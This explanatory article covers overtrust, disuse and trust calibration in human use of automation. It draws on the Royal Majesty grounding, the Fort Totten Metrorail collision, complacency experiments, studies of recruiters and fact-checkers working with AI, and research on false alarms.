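# Overtrust, disuse and trust calibration in automation: whether errors can help users avoid overreliance

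## What trust, overtrust, disuse and calibration mean

In human factors, the study of how people work with machines, automation means technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process. Examples include autopilots, collision alarms and AI systems that suggest diagnoses. Usually a person stays responsible for the outcome and has to decide whether to accept the automation's output or check it independently. People err in both directions. They tend to stop checking a machine that is dependable and to stop using one that they often see fail. *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, by the psychologist Wickens, traces more than fifty years of research on the problem back to aviation accidents. One question in that research is whether a machine's errors might help by keeping people from relying on it too much.

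The grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty is a well-documented case of relying too much on automation. On 10 June 1995, the ship was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board when it ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, listed the officers' overreliance on automation first among the probable causes.

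According to the NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver came loose about 52 minutes after the ship left port. Without satellite data, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from compass heading and speed without correcting for wind or current. It gave a series of chirps lasting one second in all and showed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The autopilot was not programmed to detect the change, so it kept steering by the estimates while wind and sea pushed the ship steadily westward.

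The officers had other evidence of the ship's position. A second receiver, the Loran-C, which works from radio stations on land, showed the correct position at the grounding site, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned on the way. The officers plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, as the master required, but they used GPS coordinates, so the plots repeated the GPS's error. The chief officer picked up a buoy on radar about where he expected the one at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and assumed it was the right one. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". He also took no action when lookouts reported red lights, and then blue and white water dead ahead.

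The crew had seen their equipment fail before. From time to time something blocked the satellite signal for a few minutes, the map on the radar display jumped about and, usually, a loud alarm sounded. They called this "chopping". The alarm compared the GPS position with the autopilot's dead reckoning. Once the GPS was also dead reckoning, from the same compass and speed log, the two positions agreed however wrong they were. The NTSB reasoned that, with no chopping and no alarm, the crew probably saw no reason to be suspicious. They were used to visible failures, which people notice without checking, but the ship ran aground because of a silent defect, an error that passes for correct work unless someone checks.

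People can also ignore warnings because there are too many of them. On 22 June 2009 a Washington Metrorail train hit a stopped train near Fort Totten station, and nine people died. A faulty track circuit, the device that detects a train on a stretch of line, had missed almost every train for five days. Those failures would have set off alarms in the control centre, but the controllers faced about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week, and these ones cleared themselves from the screen. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) concluded that so many alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers, and that nobody could have expected them to foresee the collision.

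### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so saying that the officers trusted their machine and the controllers did not trust theirs confuses the two. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance means accepting the automation's output or leaving a task to it. Earlier authors had defined trust as a belief, an intention or an act. Lee and See relate these using a scheme from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

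Whether people use automation often depends on circumstances as well as trust. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Wickens adds that people do a task themselves because they enjoy it, even when they trust the automation, and use automation they distrust because their workload is high or their employer insists. The operator of the train struck in the Metrorail accident doubted that automatic mode would stop trains properly at stations, and he repeatedly drove by hand, although the rules required automatic mode. A colleague with the same doubts who followed the rules would have relied on a system he or she distrusted.

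Trust questionnaires are easy to administer, but Wickens reports that trust and actual dependence are positively, though often weakly, correlated, and warns against using one as a stand-in for the other. In one experiment cited by Lee and See, people who scored high on a scale of complacent attitudes even caught more of the automation's failures than those who scored low (53.4% against 18.7%) when its reliability was constant. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do.

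### Misuse, disuse and two kinds of error

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. They used "disuse" to mean neglect or underuse of automation, which they said was commonly caused by false alarms. Their third term, "abuse", referred to designers and managers introducing automation without due regard for its effect on human performance, and they argued that this can promote both misuse and disuse. In place of "misuse", most later work uses "overtrust" and "overreliance", which mean trusting automation and relying on it more than its performance warrants.

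That last point matters in the case of the Royal Majesty. The installer had not connected the GPS receiver to an external alarm, although the receiver had a switch for one. The owner had bought none of the training that the autopilot's manufacturer offered. The manufacturer had written in its manual that with a faultless system "it could happen that the navigator loses interest" in overseeing it, and proposed automating the supervision as the next stage of development. The officers relied too much on the automation, but other people had set up the bridge in a way that made this easy.

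Overreliance produces errors of omission and commission. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it, as when the officers failed to notice that satellite data had stopped. A commission error is following automated advice that is wrong. The chief officer's reliance on the displayed position to identify the buoy on his radar was nearly a textbook example.

Psychologists trace both errors to automation bias, the habit of relying on automated advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested for it with 80 students on a basic flight simulator, half of whom had an automated aid. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the aided students' response rate was far lower than that of the students who had only their instruments. Parasuraman and Manzey's review,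 *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals; training and instructions did not prevent it. More recently, *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* has applied the same terms to AI agents.

A related term, complacency, means monitoring automation less than some stated standard requires and missing failures as a result. Without a standard, any missed failure would count as complacency, even if the person had good reason to be looking elsewhere. Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention, and they treat it as overlapping with automation bias.

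Disuse means ignoring or abandoning automation that would have helped, and it raises a similar difficulty. Paying attention to the alarms from the faulty circuit might have helped at Fort Totten, but a controller who investigated all 8,000 alarms that week would have had little time left to run the railway. A pattern of reliance has to be judged across all cases, including those in which nothing happens.

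### Calibration and resolution

Over a run of cases, the automation's reliability is the share it gets right, and its error rate is the share it gets wrong. A warning system can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to warn when there is a problem, and a false alarm is a warning when there is none. Calibration is the match between a user's trust and the automation's actual reliability. If an aid is right 90% of the time, a user who expects it to be right 90% of the time has calibrated trust, one who expects 99% overtrusts it, and one who expects 60% distrusts it.

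Calibration alone leaves out something important. Suppose two people work through the same 100 cases with this aid, which gets 90 right, and before every case each person states how likely the aid is to be right.

| | Trust in the 90 cases where the aid is right | Trust in the 10 cases where it is wrong | Average trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| User A | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| User B | 98% | 18% | 90% |

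Both users are calibrated on average, but only User B knows which answers to doubt. Suppose each has time to examine ten answers, and examining an answer always exposes any error in it. User A has to pick at random and can expect to find one mistake, while User B examines the ten doubtful answers and finds all ten mistakes.

User B's advantage is resolution, which in this case-by-case sense is how well trust separates the cases in which the automation is right from those in which it is wrong. Lee and See define resolution more broadly, as how precisely trust differentiates levels of capability. When resolution is poor, large changes in what the automation can do produce only small changes in trust. They also describe two kinds of specificity: functional specificity is trust that distinguishes one component or mode from another, and temporal specificity is trust that follows the automation's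 capability from moment to moment or situation to situation. Case-by-case resolution is close to temporal specificity. The Royal Majesty's officers had reasonable grounds for their general level of trust, since the navigation system had proved accurate over three and a half years, but they did not adjust that trust after the signal was gone.

### When checking pays

Nor does calibration settle how much a user should check. That is a question of vigilance, and a small calculation shows why the two come apart. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss if the error goes through and *c* the cost of the check. A user who does not check loses *p* × *L* on average. A user who checks pays *c* every time and still loses *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* on average, through errors that the check fails to find. Checking is the cheaper course when

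*c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L* < *p* × *L*, which simplifies to *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose *d* = 0.8, *L* = 100 and *c* = 2. When one output in ten is wrong, a check prevents an average loss of 8, which is more than *c*, so checking is worthwhile. When one in a hundred is wrong, a check prevents an average loss of only 0.8, which is less than *c*. The break-even point is *p* = 0.025, a reliability of 97.5%. Someone who checks everything from a 90%-reliable system, and stops when an upgrade brings it to 99%, has acted correctly both times. After the upgrade, this person will miss every silent defect but may still be perfectly calibrated. Checking a better system less is therefore not proof of overtrust. This matters when interpreting any experiment that scores people on the failures they catch, starting with the first complacency study in 1993.

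The same figures show the value of resolution. User A puts the chance of an error at 0.10 in every case, so under the rule User A makes 100 checks, at a total cost of 200. User B puts the chance at 0.02 in the 90 cases where the aid is right and at 0.82 in the ten where it is wrong. A check in the first group would save an expected 1.6, less than its cost of 2, so User B checks only the other ten cases, at a total cost of 20. Both users catch eight of the ten errors on average, but User B does so at a tenth of the cost.

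The rule does not excuse the Royal Majesty's officers. Suppose that checking the GPS against the Loran-C took $7 worth of an officer's time and was sure to expose a wrong position. If the possible loss was $7 million, the check would be worth making whenever the chance of error was above one in a million. That overstates the value of a single check, because an officer who skips it at three o'clock can still make it at four, so only part of the loss depends on any one check. If that part is a thousandth, the threshold is still only one in a thousand. Nobody knows how likely a silent failure was on that bridge, though the crew had seen the GPS lose its signal often enough to have a word for it.

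The rule's weakness in practice is that users don't know *p*. Wickens describes failures so rare (one in a thousand across all users) that the typical user never sees one. Someone who uses such a system a hundred times has about a 90% chance of seeing no errors, and could easily conclude that it makes none.

People disagree about whether errors help users avoid overreliance. Some think occasional errors keep users attentive, and a few of them would even use planted errors, which are inserted on purpose to test users or keep them alert. Others think errors mainly drive users away, even in the many cases where the system would have helped them. A third view is that users need to know where a system fails, but that making it fail more often is a poor way to teach them this.

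## The case that errors keep users attentive

The view that errors can be useful rests on two arguments, one about attention and one about incentives. According to the attention argument, people who have watched a machine perform the same way for long enough stop reviewing their early judgement of it and turn to other work. According to the incentive argument, a better machine leaves less to gain from checking it, so even a careful person will check less. In either case, a worse machine could produce a better result because the person working with it would contribute more. But the machine's performance should vary if the problem is attention, and be lower on average if the problem is incentives.

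### Constant and variable reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the best-known evidence about attention and reports the first experiments to measure how complacency affects performance. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, each participant simultaneously did a tracking task by hand, managed the fuel and monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. Automation was supposed to detect and correct each malfunction, and the participant had to step in only when it missed one.

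The automation's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it detected, stayed at about 88% or about 56% for some participants and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for others. Participants with variable reliability caught 82% of the automation's failures, and those with constant reliability caught 33%. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, participants only monitored the gauges, and they caught nearly all the failures whether reliability varied or not. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed most of them when they had other tasks and the automation's reliability was constant.

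Variation in reliability, rather than the number of errors, made the difference here. Participants whose automation missed more than four malfunctions in ten were not significantly better at catching its failures than those whose automation missed one in eight. The variable automation's average reliability was about 72%, between the two constant levels. If errors in themselves kept people alert, the participants with 56% reliability should have been the most alert.

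To explain the result, Parasuraman and colleagues used psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which a person forms an attitude on first meeting something and keeps it without re-examining it because every later encounter looks the same. Users have no reason to reconsider their view of automation that performs steadily, but when it is good for ten minutes and poor for the next ten, they repeatedly see their conclusions proved wrong.

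This fits the participants whose automation was 88% reliable better than those whose automation was 56% reliable. Someone who decided early on that the automation missed many malfunctions ought to have kept watching the gauges. But these participants may never have learned how bad it was, because inattention would have hidden many of the failures that would have made them more attentive. Suppose a participant sees every malfunction that the automation corrects and a third of those it misses. Out of 100 malfunctions, this person would see 56 successes and about 15 failures with the less reliable automation, and could reasonably estimate its reliability at 79%. With the more reliable automation, the same person would see 88 successes and 4 failures, and would estimate its reliability at 96%.

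The detection rates also give a rough count of the malfunctions that both the automation and the person missed. The table uses the 33% average for both levels of constant reliability.

| Automation | Malfunctions it misses, per 100 | Caught by the user | Caught by nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 88% reliable | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Constant, 56% reliable | 44 | 15 | 29 |
| Variable, averaging 72% | 28 | 23 | 5 |

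This is about as favourable as the evidence gets for the view that errors help. The variable automation missed more than twice as many malfunctions as the better constant system, but users caught so many of these misses that fewer malfunctions went uncaught overall. A designer could get the same benefit by making the constant system slightly more reliable. At 92% reliability it would do equally well, if users still caught a third of its failures. The variable system also gave users more work. They had to step in about 23 times per 100 malfunctions instead of 4, and while they were watching the gauges they were not watching their other tasks.

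Experiments on average reliability have had mixed results. May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) found that people caught more failures when reliability was lower, but still fewer than people who monitored entirely by hand. *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) tested 96 participants who watched several automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Participants detected failures about equally well at all three levels. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention fairly evenly among the displays, even though one was wrong six times as often as another. The type of error mattered more, as participants overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. Unlike a false alarm, a miss gives users nothing to judge, so they can notice it only if they are already looking.

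### Machines that almost never fail

Real equipment usually fails far less often than one time in eight, which both helps and hurts the attention argument. It helps because monitoring seems to be even worse when failures are very rare. In a 1996 simulation by Molloy and Parasuraman, the automation failed only once in a 30-minute session. Fewer people caught the failure when it came in the last ten minutes than in the first ten, and people with several tasks did worse than people watching one simple display.

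Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, went further by including only one failure in three sessions. This realistic level of reliability severely impaired monitoring, and monitoring declined as participants gained experience with the system. People who trusted the automation more also tended to monitor it less effectively. Similarly, the crew on the bridge of the Royal Majesty had received accurate positions for years before the critical failure.

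Varying a system's reliability to keep users attentive is difficult when the system rarely fails. If a system is right 999 times in 1,000, almost no user would notice it alternating between somewhat better and somewhat worse periods. To make the variation noticeable, a designer would have to add many more failures than the system has now, and users would have to catch nearly all of them for the change to be worth making. Parasuraman and colleagues showed that variation works when a machine fails often, but that doesn't establish whether it can work in a machine that hardly ever fails without adding too many failures. This is why some researchers have tried showing people failures during training instead.

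### How much monitoring is enough

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that the 1993 experiments had not demonstrated complacency. A person with several things to watch has to divide their attention, and the best division may give a reliable source only an occasional glance. Even someone who divides it perfectly will miss some failures between glances. To show that a person is complacent, an experimenter must work out how often an ideal monitor would look and show that this person looked less often. Parasuraman and colleagues counted missed failures without defining that rate. Moray and Inagaki also thought the word "complacency" unfair, writing that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". The passage appears in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on safety investigations.

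The objection affects what a designer should conclude from the difference between 82% and 33%, though not the difference itself. If people with constant automation were already dividing their attention well, making the automation vary would draw their attention away from tasks that needed it more.

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson, engineers at the University of Toronto, gave a partial reply in 2004. They repeated the flight simulation and recorded where participants looked, and people with constant, highly reliable automation again monitored it poorly. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* supplied the missing standard. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks and looks for the one with the lowest penalty. The best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. This is surprising, since a simple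 comparison of benefits and drawbacks suggests that more reliable automation needs fewer checks, and the result must depend on the penalties that the model assumes.

By this standard, the participants with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor inefficiently. To that extent, the 1993 conclusion holds despite Moray and Inagaki's objection. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and it should have become less efficient if they were growing complacent as they got used to a dependable machine. They may instead have been slow to learn how to divide their attention among three tasks.

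### Effort as a response to quality

In the incentive argument, people can sensibly check a better machine less, without misjudging it. In *The allocation of decision authority to human and artificial intelligence* (2020), the economists Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans considered an employer who can give the final decision to an AI or to a person. The employer wants the person to put effort into finding the best option, but a person who knows that a good AI is available as a backup has less reason to make that effort. The economists showed that an employer who wants that effort is more likely to leave the decision with the person, will invest less in making the AI reliable, and may even adopt a biased AI.

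Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, worked out a version of this argument for hiring and then tested it on professional recruiters. In the model a candidate is either suitable (*q* = 1) or unsuitable (*q* = 0), and *p* is the share of candidates who are suitable. The AI gives each candidate a score *s* between 0 and 1. The AI's precision is *a*: at *a* = 1 the scores carry no information, and as *a* grows, suitable candidates' scores cluster near 1 and unsuitable candidates' scores near 0. After seeing a score, the recruiter works out the chance that the candidate is suitable by Bayes' rule:

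P(*q* = 1 | *s*) = *s*^(*a*−1) × *p* / [*s*^(*a*−1) × *p* + (1 − *s*)^(*a*−1) × (1 − *p*)]

The recruiter can follow the AI or investigate the candidate, which costs *C* and reveals the right answer for certain. A correct decision is worth 1, so investigating is worthwhile only when the chance that the AI's recommendation is wrong exceeds *C*. This happens when the probability above lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. A more precise AI pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, so the recruiter investigates fewer candidates.

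Some numbers show how this can reduce accuracy. Suppose half the candidates are suitable and *C* = 0.1.

| | AI with *a* = 2 | AI with *a* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on its own | 75% | 87.5% |
| Candidates the recruiter investigates | 80% | 41% |
| Accuracy of recruiter and AI together | 99% | 98.4% |
| Accuracy minus the cost of investigating | 0.91 | 0.94 |

The better AI makes the final decisions slightly worse, because the recruiter investigates only half as many candidates. Dell'Acqua proved that a better AI must reduce accuracy at some point in the model. The recruiter is always right if the AI is useless, because they investigate everyone, and also if it is perfect, when they investigate nobody. Anywhere in between, the recruiter makes some errors, so accuracy plotted against the AI's precision is U-shaped.

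The last row of the table qualifies the result. With the better AI, the recruiter gives up 0.6 percentage points of accuracy but saves about half the work, and comes out ahead. So does anyone who counts the recruiter's time as a cost. The worse AI is the better choice only for people who care about accuracy and don't pay for the effort, or who lose much more from an error than the recruiter does. This is common; airline passengers, for instance, would gladly have the crew work harder. In these cases, though, the problem is that the recruiter's interests differ from the employer's, and as Dell'Acqua points out, the employer could also pay more for accuracy.

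An even more important assumption in the model is that a recruiter who makes an effort is always right. Dell'Acqua could therefore also prove that distrusting an AI too much never makes decisions less accurate, because distrust leads to extra effort. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this rules out cases in which the AI is more accurate than the person and the person wrongly overrides it. If effort improved accuracy without making it perfect, the curve would be J-shaped, with the best AI beating an unaided person.

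### The recruiters' experiment

For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters on a freelance platform at their usual rates, about $40 an hour on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' numeracy, so every decision had a right answer. The recruiters could click buttons to reveal parts of a candidate's CV, and the website recorded their clicks and time.

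Some recruiters had no AI. The others had an AI that was right in about 75%, about 85% or nearly all cases, and their instructions included this figure. They judged four applications without help and eight with the AI, receiving the right answer after each one. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications, on which they received no feedback. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters from these results because they had failed an attention check. Recruiters also stated their confidence in each decision, and combining this with correctness gave an accuracy score from 1 to 10.

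| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions that were right | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy score (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| AI recommendations followed | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, a large and clear effect. They did not click significantly more often, so they seem to have spent the time thinking about what they had already uncovered, or perhaps hesitating. The extra time also shrank. Compared with recruiters without AI, they spent 12.5 seconds longer per application in the first 16 of these applications and 7.8 seconds longer in the last 16. Their accuracy held up, but the task took only about an hour, so it is weak evidence of how long the extra attention would last over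 a working year.

The effect on accuracy is much weaker. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point between the 75% and 85% AIs, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about half the time if the two AIs were equally helpful (p = 0.52). On the 10-point score, the gap was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further controls). Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit of the 75% AI. They were more inclined to think for themselves, which helped when the AI was often wrong but hurt when it was nearly perfect. The nearly perfect AI raised the share of correct decisions by 17 percentage points among less experienced recruiters but only 11 among experienced ones.

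Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* made the study widely known. It reported that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI or no AI. The comparison with no AI is mistaken, because recruiters with the 85% AI were right slightly more often than recruiters working alone, though the difference was not statistically significant.

### Collins's criticism

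Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, compared the recruiters with the AIs themselves. Recruiters using the 85% AI were right only about 74% of the time, so they would have done better to accept all its recommendations. Recruiters using the 75% AI worked much harder but were only as accurate as that AI would have been alone. Collins concluded that recruiters should have no part in simple prediction tasks like this one.

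The share of recommendations that recruiters followed supports this criticism. Recruiters with the 85% AI rejected about 26 of every 100 recommendations, although only about 15 were wrong, so they rejected at least 11 correct ones. Those with the 75% AI rejected 47, although only about 25 were wrong, so they rejected at least 22 correct ones. The worse AI led to more scrutiny, but also to a good deal of disuse. Dell'Acqua's model doesn't allow for this, because a recruiter in the model who investigates never rejects good advice. The real recruiters, working alone, were right 72.3% of the time, less often than either AI.

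Collins also doubted that the difference in the accuracy score would replicate, because it was close to the threshold of significance, although he was more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. He noticed that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. Dell'Acqua's instructions described the 85% AI as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the 75% AI as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Collins suspected that the words, if anything, had influenced the recruiters more than the numbers. In that case, an employer might keep recruiters just as attentive by using the better AI and describing it less favorably. An experiment that paired each description with each AI could test this.

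The criticism does not defeat the incentive argument in every setting. Recruiters judging mathematical ability from a CV had little to add to the information the AI already had, but a ship's officer who can see white water ahead has information that the navigation system lacks. An organisation that would suffer from that officer's inattention also has more reason to worry about it. The argument still depends on the person being able to find the machine's errors, and that has to be shown for each job.

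### Slackening and under-use together

A much larger experiment, reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), measured how much people reduce their own effort when they see an AI's predictions and how much they under-use those predictions. The 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true and earned 35 cents for every correct answer. They could search the web, and beside each statement they saw an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true. The estimates came from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and Agarwal and colleagues had adjusted them so that, for example, 70% of the statements marked 70% were true.

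Participants did put in less effort when the AI was certain that a statement was true, spending about 40% less time on it than when the AI put the chance at 50%. They also under-used the AI's predictions, since they would have been right more often by copying its answer whenever it put the chance of truth below 33% or above 69%. They did better than the AI when it was unsure. At an estimate of 50%, where the AI's answer would be no better than a guess, they were right 62% of the time.

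People can therefore check too little and defer too little on the same statement. Participants spend less time looking for evidence because the AI is confident, then give too much weight to the little they find. Agarwal and colleagues traced nearly all of the under-use to this kind of overconfidence and very little to distrust of the AI. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, found similar under-use in a simpler task. Earlier work had found that people with an aid fall well short of the best performance it makes possible, and they tested whether this holds at different levels of reliability. Aids with 85% and 96% reliability improved people's judgements, but an aid with 60% reliability did not.

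The results also allow a direct test of the claim that a less precise AI would be a better partner. Participants were right about 73% of the time when the AI's estimate was 24%, and about 79% of the time when it was 81%, an average of 76%. If a less precise AI could not tell these two groups of statements apart, and they were equally large, it would give them all an estimate of about 52%. At that estimate participants were right only a little more than 62% of the time, so they would have made more mistakes despite working harder on every statement.

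Blurring would help if the extra effort outweighed the lost information. A graph of participants' accuracy against the AI's estimate would then bulge upwards somewhere. Agarwal and colleagues found a curve that sagged in the middle, as in the example, and a statistical test found no evidence that it bulged upwards anywhere. Their best policy therefore showed the AI's full estimate for every statement that people had to judge.

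Agarwal and colleagues checked this in a second experiment, in which each participant worked under several policies. Hiding the AI's estimates raised the time people spent on each statement from 44.6 to 48 seconds but lowered their accuracy from 72.3% to 68.9%. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the difference in effort was larger, and recruiters with the 85% AI spent nearly 40% less time than those with the 75% AI. Agarwal and colleagues cite that experiment in accepting that, in some settings, people might work hard enough with a less precise AI to make it worthwhile, though they did not in their own experiment.

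One reason may be that the fact-checkers knew how confident the AI was about each statement, so they cut back on effort mostly where an error was least likely. By contrast, the recruiters' instructions gave a single accuracy figure for all the applications. The fact-checkers also worked with an AI that was wrong about a quarter of the time, in sessions that typically lasted less than an hour. So although their results are a good test of the incentive argument, they are a poor test of the attention argument, which is about people who stop expecting a machine to fail after watching it succeed for a long time.

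In the second experiment, the most accurate policy required people to attend only to some of the statements. The AI decided the ones it was confident about, and people decided the rest after seeing the AI's estimates. This got 74.9% of the answers right. Hiding the estimates from people lowered accuracy only to 74.7%, so the policy needed little interaction between people and the AI. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. The best policy would still send people some statements, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide them all.

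## The case that errors make users give up on automation

After a machine makes mistakes, people may ignore it or switch it off instead of checking it more carefully. Most of the evidence for this comes from research on alarms and forecasting algorithms.

### Why most warnings are false

Even an accurate alarm gives mostly false warnings when the danger is rare. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is dangerous, and an alarm sounds in 99% of dangerous cases and 1% of safe ones. The table shows the expected results for 100,000 cases.

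| | Danger | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Alarm stays silent | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 warnings are right, or about 9%, so the person who checks them usually finds nothing wrong. The alarm is still right in 99,000 of the 100,000 cases, so the manufacturer can truthfully advertise it as 99% reliable. For half of the warnings to be right, the alarm would have to sound in only about one safe case in a thousand. A designer can get closer to that by making the alarm less sensitive, but then it will miss more dangers, and designers of safety equipment usually prefer false alarms to misses.

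People who have heard many false alarms tend to respond to later ones slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect, and the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book about it in the early 1980s. James Bliss and colleagues found in 1995 that about nine people in ten matched their response rate to the alarm's accuracy. If three-quarters of the alarms were true, they responded to roughly three-quarters of them. Most of the others responded to every alarm or to none.

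Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. With the alarm in the table, an operator who responded to a random 9% of warnings would respond to only about 9 of the 99 true ones. The earlier rule for when to check gives a better answer. If a missed danger causes a loss of 100, a check causes a loss of 2 and a check finds 80% of dangers, then checking after a warning prevents an average loss of 0.09 × 0.8 × 100 = 7.2. This is more than 2, so the operator should check every time, even though nearly all the warnings are false. If a missed danger causes a loss of only 20, the same check prevents an average loss of about 1.4, which is less than 2, so ignoring the alarm is reasonable. So a low response rate is disuse only if the warnings were worth the time spent checking them.

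### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer distinguished two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance means acting on the alarm when it sounds. Reliance, in Meyer's narrow sense, means assuming that all is well while the alarm is silent. In the example, 9% of warnings are correct, but only one of the 98,902 cases in which the alarm stays silent is a real problem. A sensible user would double-check the warnings and otherwise get on with other work. By this logic, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

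Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. In each of 80 half-minute trials, a student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. In half the trials the gauge left its safe range, which counted as a failure, and the student had to press a key. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that announced every failure correctly. The other two groups had aids that were right in 60% of trials. One aid's errors were all false alarms, 32 in total, and the other's were all misses, 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

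| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at telling failures from normal readings (*d′*) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Seconds to respond to a failure | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to respond after a true alarm | n/a | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

Students whose aid gave false alarms were slower than students with no aid and worse at telling failures from normal readings. They agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they were not simply ignoring them. But they took four times as long to agree as students with the perfect aid, probably because they were double-checking the gauge, and they also accepted 35% of the false alarms. Their joystick work suffered too, even in trials where the aid stayed silent. This aid never missed a failure, so they had no reason to look at the gauge until an alarm sounded. False alarms therefore reduced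 both compliance and reliance.

Misses reduced only reliance. Students whose aid missed failures responded to its alarms as fast as students with the perfect aid, and they caught 95% of the failures it missed. Supporters of useful errors hope for this attentiveness, but these students had to do most of the aid's work themselves. Their performance on the joystick task suffered, and they were no better at spotting failures than students without an aid.

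Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms do more damage than misses because people notice them more easily. Users may conclude from the false alarms that the whole system is unreliable and stop trusting it even when it is silent. Alternatively, the alarms may have been distracting, since the group with false alarms heard 72 alarms and the group with misses heard 8. The experiment was also small, with about eight students in each group, and its aid was wrong in 40% of trials, which is much worse than most real equipment.

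Other experiments have given different results. Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) found that pilots complied less with a traffic alert as it became more prone to false alarms, but did better on the task they were doing at the same time. That fits Meyer's distinction, because an alert that rarely misses anything lets pilots look elsewhere while it is silent. In some other experiments, misses also slightly reduced compliance. False alarms reliably make people less willing to act on warnings, but whether they also make people worse at their other work seems to depend on the task.

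### Alarms at work

Clinicians often dismiss drug-safety alerts, which hospital software displays when a prescribed drug may interact with another or cause an allergic reaction. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. In a 2014 study of about 157,000 alerts in outpatient care, Karen Nanji and colleagues found that clinicians overrode about 53%. Reviewers judged a sample of those overrides and considered about half appropriate. The other overrides suggest a good deal of disuse, but a high override rate could just as well mean that the software gives bad warnings.

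Air traffic control provides a more direct test, because radar recordings show whether an alert was true and what the controller did about it. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts from five control centres. These alerts warn that two aircraft are about to come too close, and 47% of them were false. The study found no evidence that controllers had learned to ignore them. Responses to true alerts were not slower or rarer at centres with more false ones, and those centres did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

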